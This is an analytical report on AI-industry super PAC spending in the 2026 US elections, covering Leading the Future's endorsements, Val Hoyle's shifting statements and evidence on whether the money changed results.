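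When Fox News first reported the pledge, it misnamed the Washington candidate, Amanda McKinney, as Angela and the retiring incumbent, Dan Newhouse, as Jim. 94.5 KATS's *Did Your Region Vote for McKinney or Duresky?* (2026) has both names right. Anyone searching FEC filings for "Angela McKinney" would wrongly conclude that the group had broken its pledge.

McKinney, a Yakima County commissioner, faced John Duresky in November. With more than 151,000 votes counted by November 5, she had 54 percent, and KATS expected her to go to Congress. Her lead came mostly from outside her home county. In Yakima County, which had cast the most votes, she led by only 466, while in Grant County she had almost twice as many votes as Duresky.

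The group usually gave incumbents only endorsements, but Obernolte was the exception. He had co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024 and had been working on a federal bill to override state laws. He and Trahan released their draft two days after California's primary. The group may have known the draft was coming, but it had enough reason to support him without knowing the date. No other House Republican had done as much to turn preemption into a detailed bill, and losing him would have set the effort back.

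### What the Democratic victory does to the endorsements

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, according to Focal News' *Georgia Rep. Brian Jack to Lead NRCC After Democratic Midterm Wave* (2026). By mid-November, The Green Papers' *2026 General Election 120th U.S. House Popular Vote* showed Democrats winning 255 of the 424 seats in its unofficial count, more than the 218 needed for a majority. In January, Democrats will choose the Speaker, set the floor schedule and chair every committee.

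Scalise loses the most, because he will stop being majority leader and lost the race for minority leader to Jim Jordan of Ohio by 106 votes to 73. Parry and Castro (2026), in *Jim Jordan elected House Minority Leader after GOP midterm losses*, describe the race as a choice between an insurgent conservative close to Trump and a veteran of the existing leadership. Rosenberg (2026), in *House Republicans Elect Jim Jordan to Lead Their Fight in Next Congress*, saw the result as a sign that House Republicans were willing to move away from part of the team that led them to defeat. Neither account suggests that AI influenced the vote. Still, the most senior House Republican to have pushed preemption will no longer speak for his party, and Jordan was not among the ten.

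Hudson will leave Congress after losing to Democrat Richard Ojeda (Wagner, 2026, *Ojeda defeats Republican campaign chairman Hudson in NC's 9th Congressional District*). WPTF's *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn’t expect to* (2026) includes his district among the Democrats' surprise wins. Hudson blamed the national result on prices, saying voters "felt gas was too high, things were too expensive", in an Associated Press story that appears on VoteWiser's *Richard Hudson*. His defeat shows a weakness in endorsing people for their posts, because they can lose even a seat that everyone assumed was safe, and the post with it.

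Guthrie and Hill will lose their chairs regardless of the results in their own districts. If they return, each could become his committee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Republican rules generally limit a member to six years as a committee's chair or ranking member, and both men took over only in 2025. A ranking member can't schedule a hearing or a markup, but he leads his party's negotiations on a bill, which could still matter a great deal for AI. Democrats will need some Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and Trump's signature unless they can override a veto. If they want stronger federal safeguards, they may have to offer preemption in return, and the ranking member on Energy and Commerce would be one of the negotiators.

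Barr and Letlow remain valuable to the group partly because of the same arithmetic. They give up their House committee seats, but as senators they can help block a bill they dislike, which a House member in the minority usually can't do. Hern also gave up his House seat to run for the Senate, so his policy post ends too. Fedorchak, Baumgartner and Gooden had no full committee chairmanships to lose.

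Democratic control of the House also makes the group's Democratic endorsements more useful. Torres and Gottheimer, whom White lists as winners, sit on Financial Services and will be in the majority there in January. Hill, their partner on the bill about testing AI in finance, will be in the minority at best. The group had endorsed 22 House Republicans in April and May and only eight Democrats by early May, a balance that looked sensible while Republicans ran the House.

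Scalise and Guthrie keep their powers until the new Congress meets on January 3, about seven and a half months after the group endorsed them. Republicans returned to Washington after the election looking for ways to pass as much of their agenda as possible before then, but by early December neither man had brought the FRONTIER Act to the House floor.

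## Val Hoyle's changing response to her endorsement

Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon changed her attitude to Leading the Future within days in May 2026, but her stated views on AI regulation hardly changed. Her office first distanced itself from the group and then defended the endorsement, probably after someone at the group contacted it. Nobody has confirmed this, and confusion among Hoyle's staff could explain part of the reversal. Hoyle won her primary easily on May 19. She won again in November, after her Republican opponent ran a television ad about the AI money.

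### The three Democratic endorsements

Two of the three Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed on May 8 had publicly opposed preemption. In November 2025, Hoyle and Rob Menendez of New Jersey were among about 80 House Democrats who signed a letter to congressional leaders, published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), objecting to blocking state AI laws through the annual defence bill or an executive order. The third, Ritchie Torres of New York, did not sign.

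Yvette Clarke, whom the group had endorsed in April, also signed. By early May, the group had endorsed eight Democrats, three of whom had opposed its position six months earlier. The group seems to have wanted Democrats it could work with, even if they didn't yet agree with it. That fits the "broad coalition" Josh Vlasto described to Axios.

Leading the Future declined to tell Transformer why it had chosen Hoyle. One plausible reason is that she was Oregon's labor commissioner before she entered Congress, and her campaign emphasises her union roots. Many Democrats worry that people will lose their jobs to AI, so Hoyle would broaden the coalition more than another ally of the finance or technology industries would.

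Menendez's representatives didn't respond to Transformer's questions, and Torres's spokesperson didn't answer specific ones. Hoyle's office answered several times.

### From the first statement to the last

When Transformer contacted Hoyle the week after the endorsement, she replied that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". She said she favoured innovation, "but not at the cost of people's well-being". Her statement didn't reject the endorsement, but Transformer reasonably read it as criticism of a group whose donors many people suspect of putting growth ahead of jobs and safety.

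Her spokesperson, Edward Walrod, said that Hoyle hadn't sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when the group published it. He added that she didn't actively seek support from "groups that do not advance the common good".

The reporter then asked Leading the Future for comment. Shortly afterwards, Hoyle and Walrod sent a new statement in which Hoyle refused to "ignore industry and deny workers a seat at the table". She wanted to help ensure that "we are part of the conversation" and called for "a broad federal framework based on common sense".

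Her office revised that statement several times. In the last version, Hoyle said Leading the Future had endorsed her because it was "working to build a broader coalition around AI regulation". She said she didn't believe that "we can put our heads in the sand and ignore the industry". She also asked for clear federal rules that would protect consumers, include workers in the discussion and keep the United States from falling behind.

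By the end, Hoyle was explaining the group's reasons for endorsing her, which the group itself had declined to do.

### The questionnaire and the ads

Walrod also told Transformer that the endorsement came after Hoyle filled out a candidate questionnaire from Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. Interest groups often use such questionnaires to decide whom to support, which weakens his claim that she hadn't sought the endorsement. It doesn't disprove the claim, because candidates receive many questionnaires and Hoyle may not have connected this one with Leading the Future, whose name is quite different.

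Her answers, which aren't public, would be the best evidence of what she had told the industry about preemption before the endorsement. FEC rules allowed her to answer the group's questions about legislation without making its later ads coordinated spending, as long as she didn't discuss her campaign's plans or needs.

Walrod's statement about money is harder to defend. He said that Leading the Future had neither given the campaign money nor spent any on Hoyle, "to our knowledge or based on public disclosure", so there were "no finances to necessarily reject". But Think Big, which Leading the Future funds, had disclosed $275,555 in spending for Hoyle on the day of the endorsement, and the total had reached $292,419 when Transformer published its report.

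Walrod's claim may have been literally true of Leading the Future, which leaves election ads to its affiliates. But a search for spending on Hoyle's race would have turned up Think Big's ads immediately.

Think Big's spending was large for this race. By the end of March, Hoyle's main challenger, Melissa Bird, had raised $54,309, less than a fifth of what Think Big would spend. Hoyle's campaign had spent $586,589. Think Big paid for digital advertising, text messages and a video, according to *AI, data centers take center stage in rematch* (2026), a report from Oregon Public Broadcasting.

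### Why a candidate can disavow the money but not refuse it

A candidate can't return an independent expenditure as she could a contribution, because the money never goes to her campaign. A super PAC also doesn't need her permission to run an ad or her help to get footage. OPB found that the material in Think Big's video seemed to come from clips Hoyle posted publicly during her 2022 campaign.

A candidate can disavow the support by telling voters that she doesn't want it and publicly asking the group to stop. Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois House, did something similar when he told the Chicago Tribune that he didn't want the support of Making Our Tomorrow, a state PAC funded by Meta.

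A disavowal has no legal force, so the group can keep running the ads, but it gives the candidate an answer when a rival mentions the money. It also loses the candidate the goodwill of an organisation that may have a lot left to spend. Given the group's campaign against Alex Bores, a Democrat might hesitate to embarrass it. Walrod was right that Hoyle had no money to return, but Hoyle could still have disavowed the ads.

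### Pressure, a mistake or a consistent position

The timing is the main evidence that Leading the Future influenced Hoyle's reversal. Her office had already answered the reporter, and the only known development before it wrote again was that the group had learned of the story. The new statements also resembled the group's language, using terms very similar to the "broad coalition" and national framework that Vlasto had spoken of.

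But Hoyle's staff could have taken Vlasto's words from Axios, which had published them on May 8. Even if someone from the group called the office, the caller may only have mentioned the questionnaire and asked for a friendlier reply. A threat would have had little force in the primary, which was only days away and which Hoyle was strongly favoured to win. The general election gave her more reason for caution.

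A staff mistake could easily explain Walrod's claim about spending. Transformer acknowledged that Hoyle's team might have missed the connection between Think Big and Leading the Future. The staff might also have missed the connection with Build American AI, and so called the endorsement unsought before realising that Hoyle had filled out a form for the same network. That would explain a correction, but not why Hoyle then defended the group's motives.

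Her views on policy were more consistent, as her statements over ten months show:

| Date | On federal rules | On preemption | On the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Offered, with the other signers, to work on "robust federal legislation" | Opposed the attempt to add it to the defence bill | Called that attempt a "Big Tech backroom deal" |
| May 2026, first statement | Wanted AI regulated to protect workers and the public | No position given | Supported innovation, but not at people's expense |
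| May 2026, last statement | Wanted clear federal rules, with workers involved | No position given | Would not ignore it |
| September 2026 | Wanted federal legislation "quickly" | No position given | Said it also wanted clarity but disagreed with some of her views |

The November letter does not rule out a federal law that replaces some state rules. Its signers objected to blocking state laws "without any meaningful federal alternative in place". They also praised California's SB 53 as a law that could be aligned with a future federal framework. Lori Trahan signed the letter and eight months later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has its own preemption clause. Hoyle could have held the same combination of views.

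After surveying its members, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, also opposed adding preemption to the defence bill. It described state laws as Americans' only recourse against harm from AI. That objection would be much weaker if Congress passed strong federal rules.

However, Hoyle had used harsher language than the letter, calling the attempt "outrageous" and "government overreach", according to Transformer. Someone who considers it overreach for Washington to override state laws has a reason to oppose preemption even when it comes with federal safeguards. In her reported statements since May, Hoyle has not said whether she still holds that view.

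The most likely explanation combines all three. Hoyle did want federal rules and a role for workers in writing them. Her staff answered the first questions without knowing enough about the network, and the office then decided not to offend it. Only the questionnaire or the office's messages with the group would show how much the group influenced that decision.

### Why AI money can cost a Democrat votes

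Hoyle's first response was the safer one in a Democratic primary. In April, The Tech Oversight Project and its allies had given Democrats a partisan reason, as well as a policy one, to reject Leading the Future. In a letter, they called the group's funders "Donald Trump's biggest backers" and accused the AI industry of profiting from surveillance work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Hoyle was especially vulnerable to that charge because she wants to abolish ICE.

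The coalition argued that rejecting the support would show Democrats' commitment to children, workers and immigrants. Transformer wrote that Hoyle would have been the first candidate to distance herself publicly from a Leading the Future endorsement, so apparently none of the five members the coalition named had rejected the support by mid-May.

Bird had already criticised Hoyle for taking money from corporate PACs and promised to do everything she could to fight data centres. Candidates elsewhere also made an issue of the industry's money. In New York's 12th district, Jack Schlossberg boasted of not taking AI PAC money, although Ron Conway, who helps fund Think Big, had given to his campaign. In Utah, the Democrat Nate Blouin and the Republican Lyman both focused on connections to Big Tech, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*.

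Support from Public First, the rival network that wants stronger safeguards, can also expose a candidate to attack. Valerie Foushee's opponent in North Carolina attacked her for taking its money, though she still won. In California, Saikat Chakrabarti criticised Scott Wiener over its support, even though Wiener wrote SB 53. An opponent can tell voters that a candidate is backed by AI money without explaining which rules the donors want.

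The available polls help to explain why rivals keep trying it:

- A Gallup survey cited in the November letter found that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. Among Democrats the figure was 88 percent.
- PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition to data centres rose from 49 percent in an Annenberg poll earlier in 2026 to 61 percent in the summer.
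- In polling on Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, 88 percent of Democrats thought the downsides of data centres outweighed the benefits, according to Semafor's *Progressives' Midwest insurgency is powered by the growing data center backlash*.

None of these polls measured how voters react to a super PAC's support. A voter could want AI safety rules and still accept Leading the Future's claim that it wants federal safeguards too. The Guardrails Alliance poll provides the closest evidence. Most of its respondents said such support would put them off a candidate, but people often tell pollsters that something will change their vote when it won't.

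How much voters care about AI matters as much as what they think of it. Blue Rose Research, a political consultancy, told Transformer that AI was rising among voters' priorities faster than any other issue it tracked, although many issues still ranked higher. Transformer contrasts this with cryptocurrency in 2024, when candidates could benefit from Fairshake's money with little criticism because few voters cared about the subject. Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's methods, but voters were starting to care about AI.

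### Hoyle's two elections

Hoyle won the primary with 75.2 percent of the vote, ahead of Bird with 21.7 percent and Daniel Bahlen with 2.5 percent. In her campaign's victory statement, *Rep. Val Hoyle Wins OR-4 Primary* (2026), Hoyle spoke of fair elections, abortion, workers' protections and immigrants, but not AI.

Bird did better among the ballots that officials counted last. She had 19.3 percent when OPB (2026) updated its results on the evening of May 20, with about three-quarters of the vote reported, and won 27 percent of the votes added after that. Some of those ballots came from people who voted late enough to have seen Transformer's story, but few of them are likely to have read a specialist publication on AI policy, and late voters in Oregon are often younger and further left anyway. Bird still finished more than 49,000 votes behind.

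The AI money caused Hoyle more trouble in the autumn, when she faced Monique DeSpain, a retired Air Force colonel she had beaten in 2024. In her first television ad of the campaign, DeSpain claimed that Hoyle had "taken thousands from the AI companies driving the data center boom". OPB traced the claim to Think Big's $292,000 in independent expenditures. The ad was misleading because Hoyle had not taken that money, but it shows that the legal distinction between contributions and independent expenditures does little to protect a candidate.

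Other Republicans used similar attacks. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that Tom Tiffany, the party's nominee for governor of Wisconsin, ran ads calling his opponent "data center David Crowley". Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest* (2026) credited opposition to data centers with already deciding a state race in the technology region around Portland, outside Hoyle's district.

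Hoyle called DeSpain "desperate" in a September interview. She said she hadn't accepted money from AI companies and didn't control what outside groups spent. "Nobody is going to buy my vote," she said. DeSpain answered that Hoyle had flip-flopped on AI and data centres, and that communities should be able to reject a data centre they didn't want.

In the same interview, Hoyle said she had co-sponsored or voted for several bills on AI and data centres. They included the Ratepayer Protection Act and the House version of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Her support for the Sanders bill is the best evidence that Think Big's ads didn't win her agreement, since few proposals conflict more with what the group's donors want. Supporting it was also fairly safe, because the bill had almost no chance of passing a Republican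 Congress. Hoyle was not among the original co-sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to the federal framework she had asked for.

By election night, the AI money was no longer prominent in the coverage. OPB's *Democratic incumbent Val Hoyle ahead in race* (2026) described DeSpain's attacks over Hoyle's late disclosure of stock trades and over past donations from a scandal-hit cannabis company, but did not mention AI. The Cook Political Report rated the seat solidly Democratic. The Corvallis Advocate's *Here's the Latest Statewide Election Results and What They Mean* (2026) reported that Hoyle won 53.7 percent to 42.7 and that Oregon's five other House members also kept their seats.

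Her margin grew from about 8 points in 2024 to 11, a small gain in a very good year for Democrats. Two other Oregon Democrats improved by more:

| District | Democrat | Democratic share in 2026 | Change in Democratic share since 2024 | Change in Republican share since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | Val Hoyle | 53.7% | +1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| 5th | Janelle Bynum | 53.9% | +6.2 points | −1.2 points |
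| 6th | Andrea Salinas | 58.5% | +5.1 points | −5.1 points |

The comparison is less damaging to Hoyle than it looks. Bynum gained mostly from a fall in the vote for minor candidates, and her Republican opponent's share fell by the same amount as DeSpain's. Salinas's opponent had raised only about $5,000 by late May, whereas DeSpain had raised $922,000 by mid-October. Hoyle may have lost some votes because of the AI ad, but DeSpain attacked her on too many other subjects for the results to show how many.

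## What the results say about the effect of the money

By early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Many of the winners would probably have won anyway, and the group did much worse in the few races where it faced serious opposition. Its largest general election bet, on Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed. The money may have helped some newcomers win open primaries. It may also have bought influence over members who were always going to win, but there is little evidence of that so far.

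### Why a win rate doesn't measure effect

When CNBC published its count on July 9, two of the group's 28 candidates had not yet had their primaries, and 25 of the other 26 had won, or 96 percent. To measure the money's effect, we would also need to know how many of the 26 would have won without it.

In a hypothetical case, two groups each back candidates in 26 primaries. One backs strong favourites with ads that have no effect, and the other backs underdogs with ads that work very well.

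| | Group backing favourites | Group backing underdogs |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate's chance without the money | 96% | 30% |
| Each candidate's chance with the money | 96% | 50% |
| Expected wins without the money | 25 | 8 |
| Expected wins with the money | 25 | 13 |
| Win rate | 96% | 50% |
| Nominations gained by spending | 0 | 5 |

The group backing favourites has almost twice the win rate, although its spending changed nothing.

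Whether Leading the Future's record is good evidence that its ads helped depends on how strong its candidates were beforehand. If each of the 26 had a 90 percent chance of winning without help, and the races were independent, a group with useless ads would still see 25 or more of them win about a quarter of the time. If each had only an 80 percent chance, that would happen about 2 percent of the time, and the record would be good evidence that the ads helped.

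The higher figure seems closer to the truth. Some of the group's candidates were sitting members of the House, and only four House members lost renomination in 2024. Trump had endorsed Letlow, Hern and Barr before American Mission did most of its spending for them, and his candidates rarely lose Republican primaries.

The money is most likely to have mattered in open primaries. In April, when the group promised to help Jim Kingston in Georgia, Trump had not taken a side in the race, and Fox News said outside money could prove decisive. Kingston won, but he is also the son of a former congressman who held the same seat for 22 years, so even in this race it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

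Public First had a similar record. By CNBC's count, it had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one, Alex Bores's. The two networks want different laws, but both could report win rates above 90 percent, partly because they sometimes supported the same candidate, as they did with Hern.

### Fairshake's easy wins and expensive attacks

Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future is modeled, also advertises its win rate. After the November election, a spokesman said that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White attributes this to a "back the winners" strategy, in which crypto super PACs put fairly small sums into many races that their candidates are almost certain to win. The strategy rewards politicians for their loyalty and raises the win rate.

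White separated Fairshake's races by how competitive they were:

| Type of race | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |

These add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly below Fairshake's own count. Fairshake's record looks even worse when measured in dollars, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

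Fairshake also attacks politicians who oppose it. The Argument reports that Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, along with the $10 million against Katie Porter in California. All three lost. The easy wins make the network look powerful, and the attacks give other politicians a reason to fear it.

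Brown's two elections show why it is hard to attribute such defeats to the money. In 2024 he lost in a year when Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, and Fairshake claimed responsibility. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. He ran in the same state both times and won when the spending was higher, so the national mood probably mattered more than the ads in at least one of those years.

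For the AI groups, a smaller version of White's count is possible. The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed twelve competitive races with a known winner. AI groups had spent money in nine of them, either in the primary or in the general election:

| AI group | What it supports | On the winning side | On the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|
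| Leading the Future | One federal AI law | None | South Carolina Senate, North Carolina 1st |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Nebraska Senate, Colorado 8th | Alabama 2nd |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation | North Carolina 1st | None |
| Alliance for a Better Future | AI development, from a conservative position | None | Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate |

Leading the Future lost both of its races. Two races are far too few for a meaningful win rate, and four other races were still too close to call. The table also makes the groups that opposed Republicans look more effective than they were, because Democrats did so well nationally. In six of the seven losses in the right-hand column, Republicans lost seats or contests that their party would hope to win in an ordinary year. The seventh loss was in Michigan.

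The AI networks took more risks in the primaries than they would have by backing only likely winners. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it in races with uncertain outcomes. But $21.3 million of the total went to the contest over Bores.

### Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois

Jackson was trying to return to the House seat he had resigned in 2012, before he went to prison for spending campaign funds on himself. Think Big spent $1.4 million supporting him, according to Citation Needed, more than the network spent on any other House candidate it supported. He lost the primary in March.

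Fortune (2026) reported that Public First's side spent about $1 million against him, so the two networks' ads may have largely cancelled each other out. Crypto groups also spent heavily in Illinois. Most of the tech industry's ads there promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned AI or cryptocurrency. The amount of industry money still became contentious in the campaigns.

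Think Big spent $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, another former member of Congress trying to win back an old seat near Chicago, and she won her race the same day. The sums were similar, but Bean didn't have Jackson's criminal conviction. The candidates and their opponents probably explain the different results more than anything Think Big did.

### Alex Bores in New York

In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all super PACs that favoured stronger AI safety rules at $19 million. Bores finished a close second on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 percent.

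Leading the Future succeeded if it only wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, but it is much less clear that it got a member it preferred. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supports a moratorium on building data centres. By October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

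Some of the group's critics think the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

The attacks made Bores famous, and they probably drew in some of the money that supported him. But little-known candidates often rise in the polls during a campaign, and $15 million of supportive advertising would help almost any candidate. Encode AI also wants stricter regulation, so it has an interest in showing that attacks like these backfire.

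The race disappointed Public First as well, and each side could argue that the other's spending had failed. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and still lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that Bores's supporters had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

Asked about the result, Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". An article on Encode AI's website quotes an unnamed person familiar with the group's strategy as saying that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. The later filings fit that prediction: by December, the network had reported no significant spending against any other candidate.

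### Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina

Flint's race in Montana's 1st district looked much safer than Bores's or Jackson's. Trump had already endorsed him when the group promised its support in April, and Fox News described the district as reliably Republican. Flint won the June primary, and American Mission's reported spending for him was $590,428.

But on the morning after the November election, White listed the race as too close to call. Flint could have used more help in the autumn, and the network could easily have afforded it. American Mission's total for him in November was the same as before the primary, so it apparently spent nothing on his general election campaign, which turned out to be the difficult part.

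The same thing happened to Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st district. The network spent $509,000 helping her win the March primary, in a district Republicans had just redrawn to be more favourable to Trump. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) listed her win among the group's early successes. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

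In July, both candidates counted towards the group's 25 wins. A primary victory helps change federal law only if the candidate then gets to Congress, and in these two districts the primary didn't decide who would win the seat.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

The network spent $5.2 million supporting Graham, the Republican nominee for the Senate, more than it spent supporting any other candidate. White counted nearly $4.1 million the day after the election, and Stan counted $4.8 million a day later. Their totals were probably lower because the last reports took time to appear. American Mission supported Graham from her primary runoff onwards, and Building the Future joined in October.

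Annie Andrews, the Democratic nominee, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won, but her win does not establish that the AI money caused Graham's loss. Using a committee devoted to data centres was a strange choice in a year when voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and it made the nickname easier to defend. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger about data centres with helping Democrats win key races.

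However, Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, where White listed no AI money, and in Kansas, where an AI group had spent only $81,000. They could have lost South Carolina without Leading the Future's spending too. The result is good evidence that $5.2 million wasn't enough for Graham to win, but much weaker evidence that the money caused the loss.

The network spent $15.9 million, or 42 percent of its independent expenditures, on the races involving Jackson, Bores, Flint, Buckhout and Graham. Only the campaign against Bores clearly ended as the group wanted, and the winner of that race has views similar to his.

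### Holding back in the general election

After the primaries, the AI groups put little of their money into the contests that would decide control of Congress. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records and independent race ratings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), citing the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26.

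The final figure for the group was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. "Mostly in safe seats" describes the number of races better than the dollars, because Graham's share of the $10 million must have been large, even without the network's spending on her runoff. The late support for her also means the final share of AI money in contested races was probably somewhat higher than 5 percent.

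Even so, the network finished with just over $20 million, about twice what it had spent on the whole general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If the group had reached the same conclusion, it would have had good reason to avoid close races. An opponent could attack a candidate over the group's support, as Hoyle's opponent did in Oregon, and losing even a few votes could matter in a close race.

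Leading the Future may also have been saving its money, since Hashim and Irwin reported that it received no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim suspected that it would regroup with a more partisan plan for 2028. Another possibility is that the group never cared much which party won, because a network that hopes to work with whoever controls Congress has little to gain from helping one party take seats from the other. In that case, its support for Graham was an exception.

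### What the industry said about its results

The group's public statements focused on how many allies it was gaining. In April it cited its primary victories as a reason to enter more races. In July its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its resources would let it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a member who was already safe counts as much as one who needed help, so a high win rate is evidence of success. This is a reasonable measure, but the group can't also use it to claim that its ads won those races.

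OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was much more negative, telling Politico in October that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working. The admission was notable because Greg Brockman had donated to Leading the Future. But Altman was talking mainly about public opinion. In *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), ИноСМИ's Russian translation of the interview, he doubted that money in politics would make people like AI more and thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried them. He also had a reason to be critical, because he wanted to distance OpenAI from the investors behind Leading the Future.

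Hashim and Irwin cite a Politico report in which Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, said that Conway, another donor, regretted giving the operation money. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Stan pointed out that most Republicans backed by either network, Public First's included, had lost in the closest races.

### What research has found about campaign spending

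Political scientists have had the same difficulty separating the effect of money from the strength of the candidates who attract it. One solution is to run experiments in which a campaign contacts a random selection of voters and leaves others alone. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect of contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

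The experiments did find effects in primaries and ballot measures. In a general election, most voters already know which party they prefer, and an ad or a knock on the door rarely changes that. In a primary, voters can't rely on party labels, so a little information can change their minds. Most of them tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, so the results are less informative about television and online ads.

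In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared places that saw different amounts of television advertising between 2000 and 2018, including neighbouring counties in different television markets. They found that advertising won votes in general elections, and that its effect was much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races. They concluded that it worked mainly by persuading people rather than by getting supporters to vote.

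The two studies reach different conclusions about whether general election advertising works, but both suggest that advertising works best when voters know little about the candidates. Leading the Future's spending was partly consistent with this. Almost three-quarters of its independent expenditures went to primaries, if WIRED's figure of $10 million for the general election is right, and it helped newcomers such as Kingston and Flint. Advertising made less sense for Barr once he had Trump's endorsement and a large lead, and for Letlow and Hern after they had won their nominations.

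In an experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomly varied where and when about $2 million of ads ran. The ads moved opinion strongly, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or two. Voters who saw American Mission's ads for Flint in May probably weren't thinking about them in November.

None of this research tested ads from an industry as unpopular as AI. The network's ads seldom mentioned AI, which probably protected them, but opponents and reporters could still tell voters who had paid for them. The ads' benefit has to be weighed against the harm from attacks over their funding, and in most of these races no one has measured either.

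### Influence over members who would have won anyway

An ad that wins no votes could still be worth buying if it makes a member of Congress more willing to listen to the group that paid for it. This would explain why the group spent so much on safe candidates. Astral Codex Ten describes the usual PAC strategy as giving to the incumbent when the incumbent will obviously win, and to both sides when the race is close. Safe members want the money because they can pass it on to colleagues or their party, which helps them rise in Congress.

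That explanation works for ordinary contributions, but not for most of what Leading the Future does, because a member can't pass on an independent expenditure. Torres, for instance, couldn't give a colleague any part of the $1.1 million that Think Big spent on him. Such ads give a safe member a kind of insurance, because a group that has helped once might help again if a serious challenger appeared, and might otherwise help the challenger.

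There is good experimental evidence that money brings access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters, all of them political donors. The group told randomly chosen offices that the supporters were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Members and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew about the donations.

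The experiment tested whether direct contributions help donors get meetings, so it doesn't show whether outside ads affect how members vote. Still, the contributions were tiny compared with what Think Big and American Mission spent. A member who had benefited from several hundred thousand dollars of advertising would very likely take a call from the people who paid for it.

The most encouraging precedent for Leading the Future comes from the cryptocurrency industry. After Fairshake's success in 2024, Congress passed a law on stablecoins and made progress on the wider market rules the industry wanted. Fear of Fairshake may well have contributed, but Trump and most Republicans also supported those measures, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

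So far, several members the group supported have taken positions on AI that its donors are unlikely to welcome. Hoyle backed the House version of the Sanders bill on superintelligence after Think Big had advertised for her. The network also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin take this as a sign that the group had strayed from its mission.

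The spending on Moran could also have been an attempt to change his mind, since a group seeking to persuade would spend money on people who disagreed with it. But the spending would look the same if the group were rewarding him for something else or adding a safe seat to raise its win rate.

Better evidence would have to come from what members do afterwards. A researcher could compare members who received the network's support with unsupported members of the same party, on similar committees and in equally safe seats. If the two groups had similar records on AI before 2026, any later difference in their bills, amendments and votes would be some evidence of influence. Comparing each member with their own earlier record would matter most, because the network often picked people who already agreed with it.

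Private contacts are harder to study because federal lobbying reports list the chamber or agency contacted, but not the individual members. The effect of fear is harder still to study, because legislators who quietly drop an AI bill to avoid being targeted like Bores leave no record of the decision. At least some legislators weren't afraid. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, campaigned against AI super PAC money after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He won his race for the state Senate in June and promised to keep working on AI.

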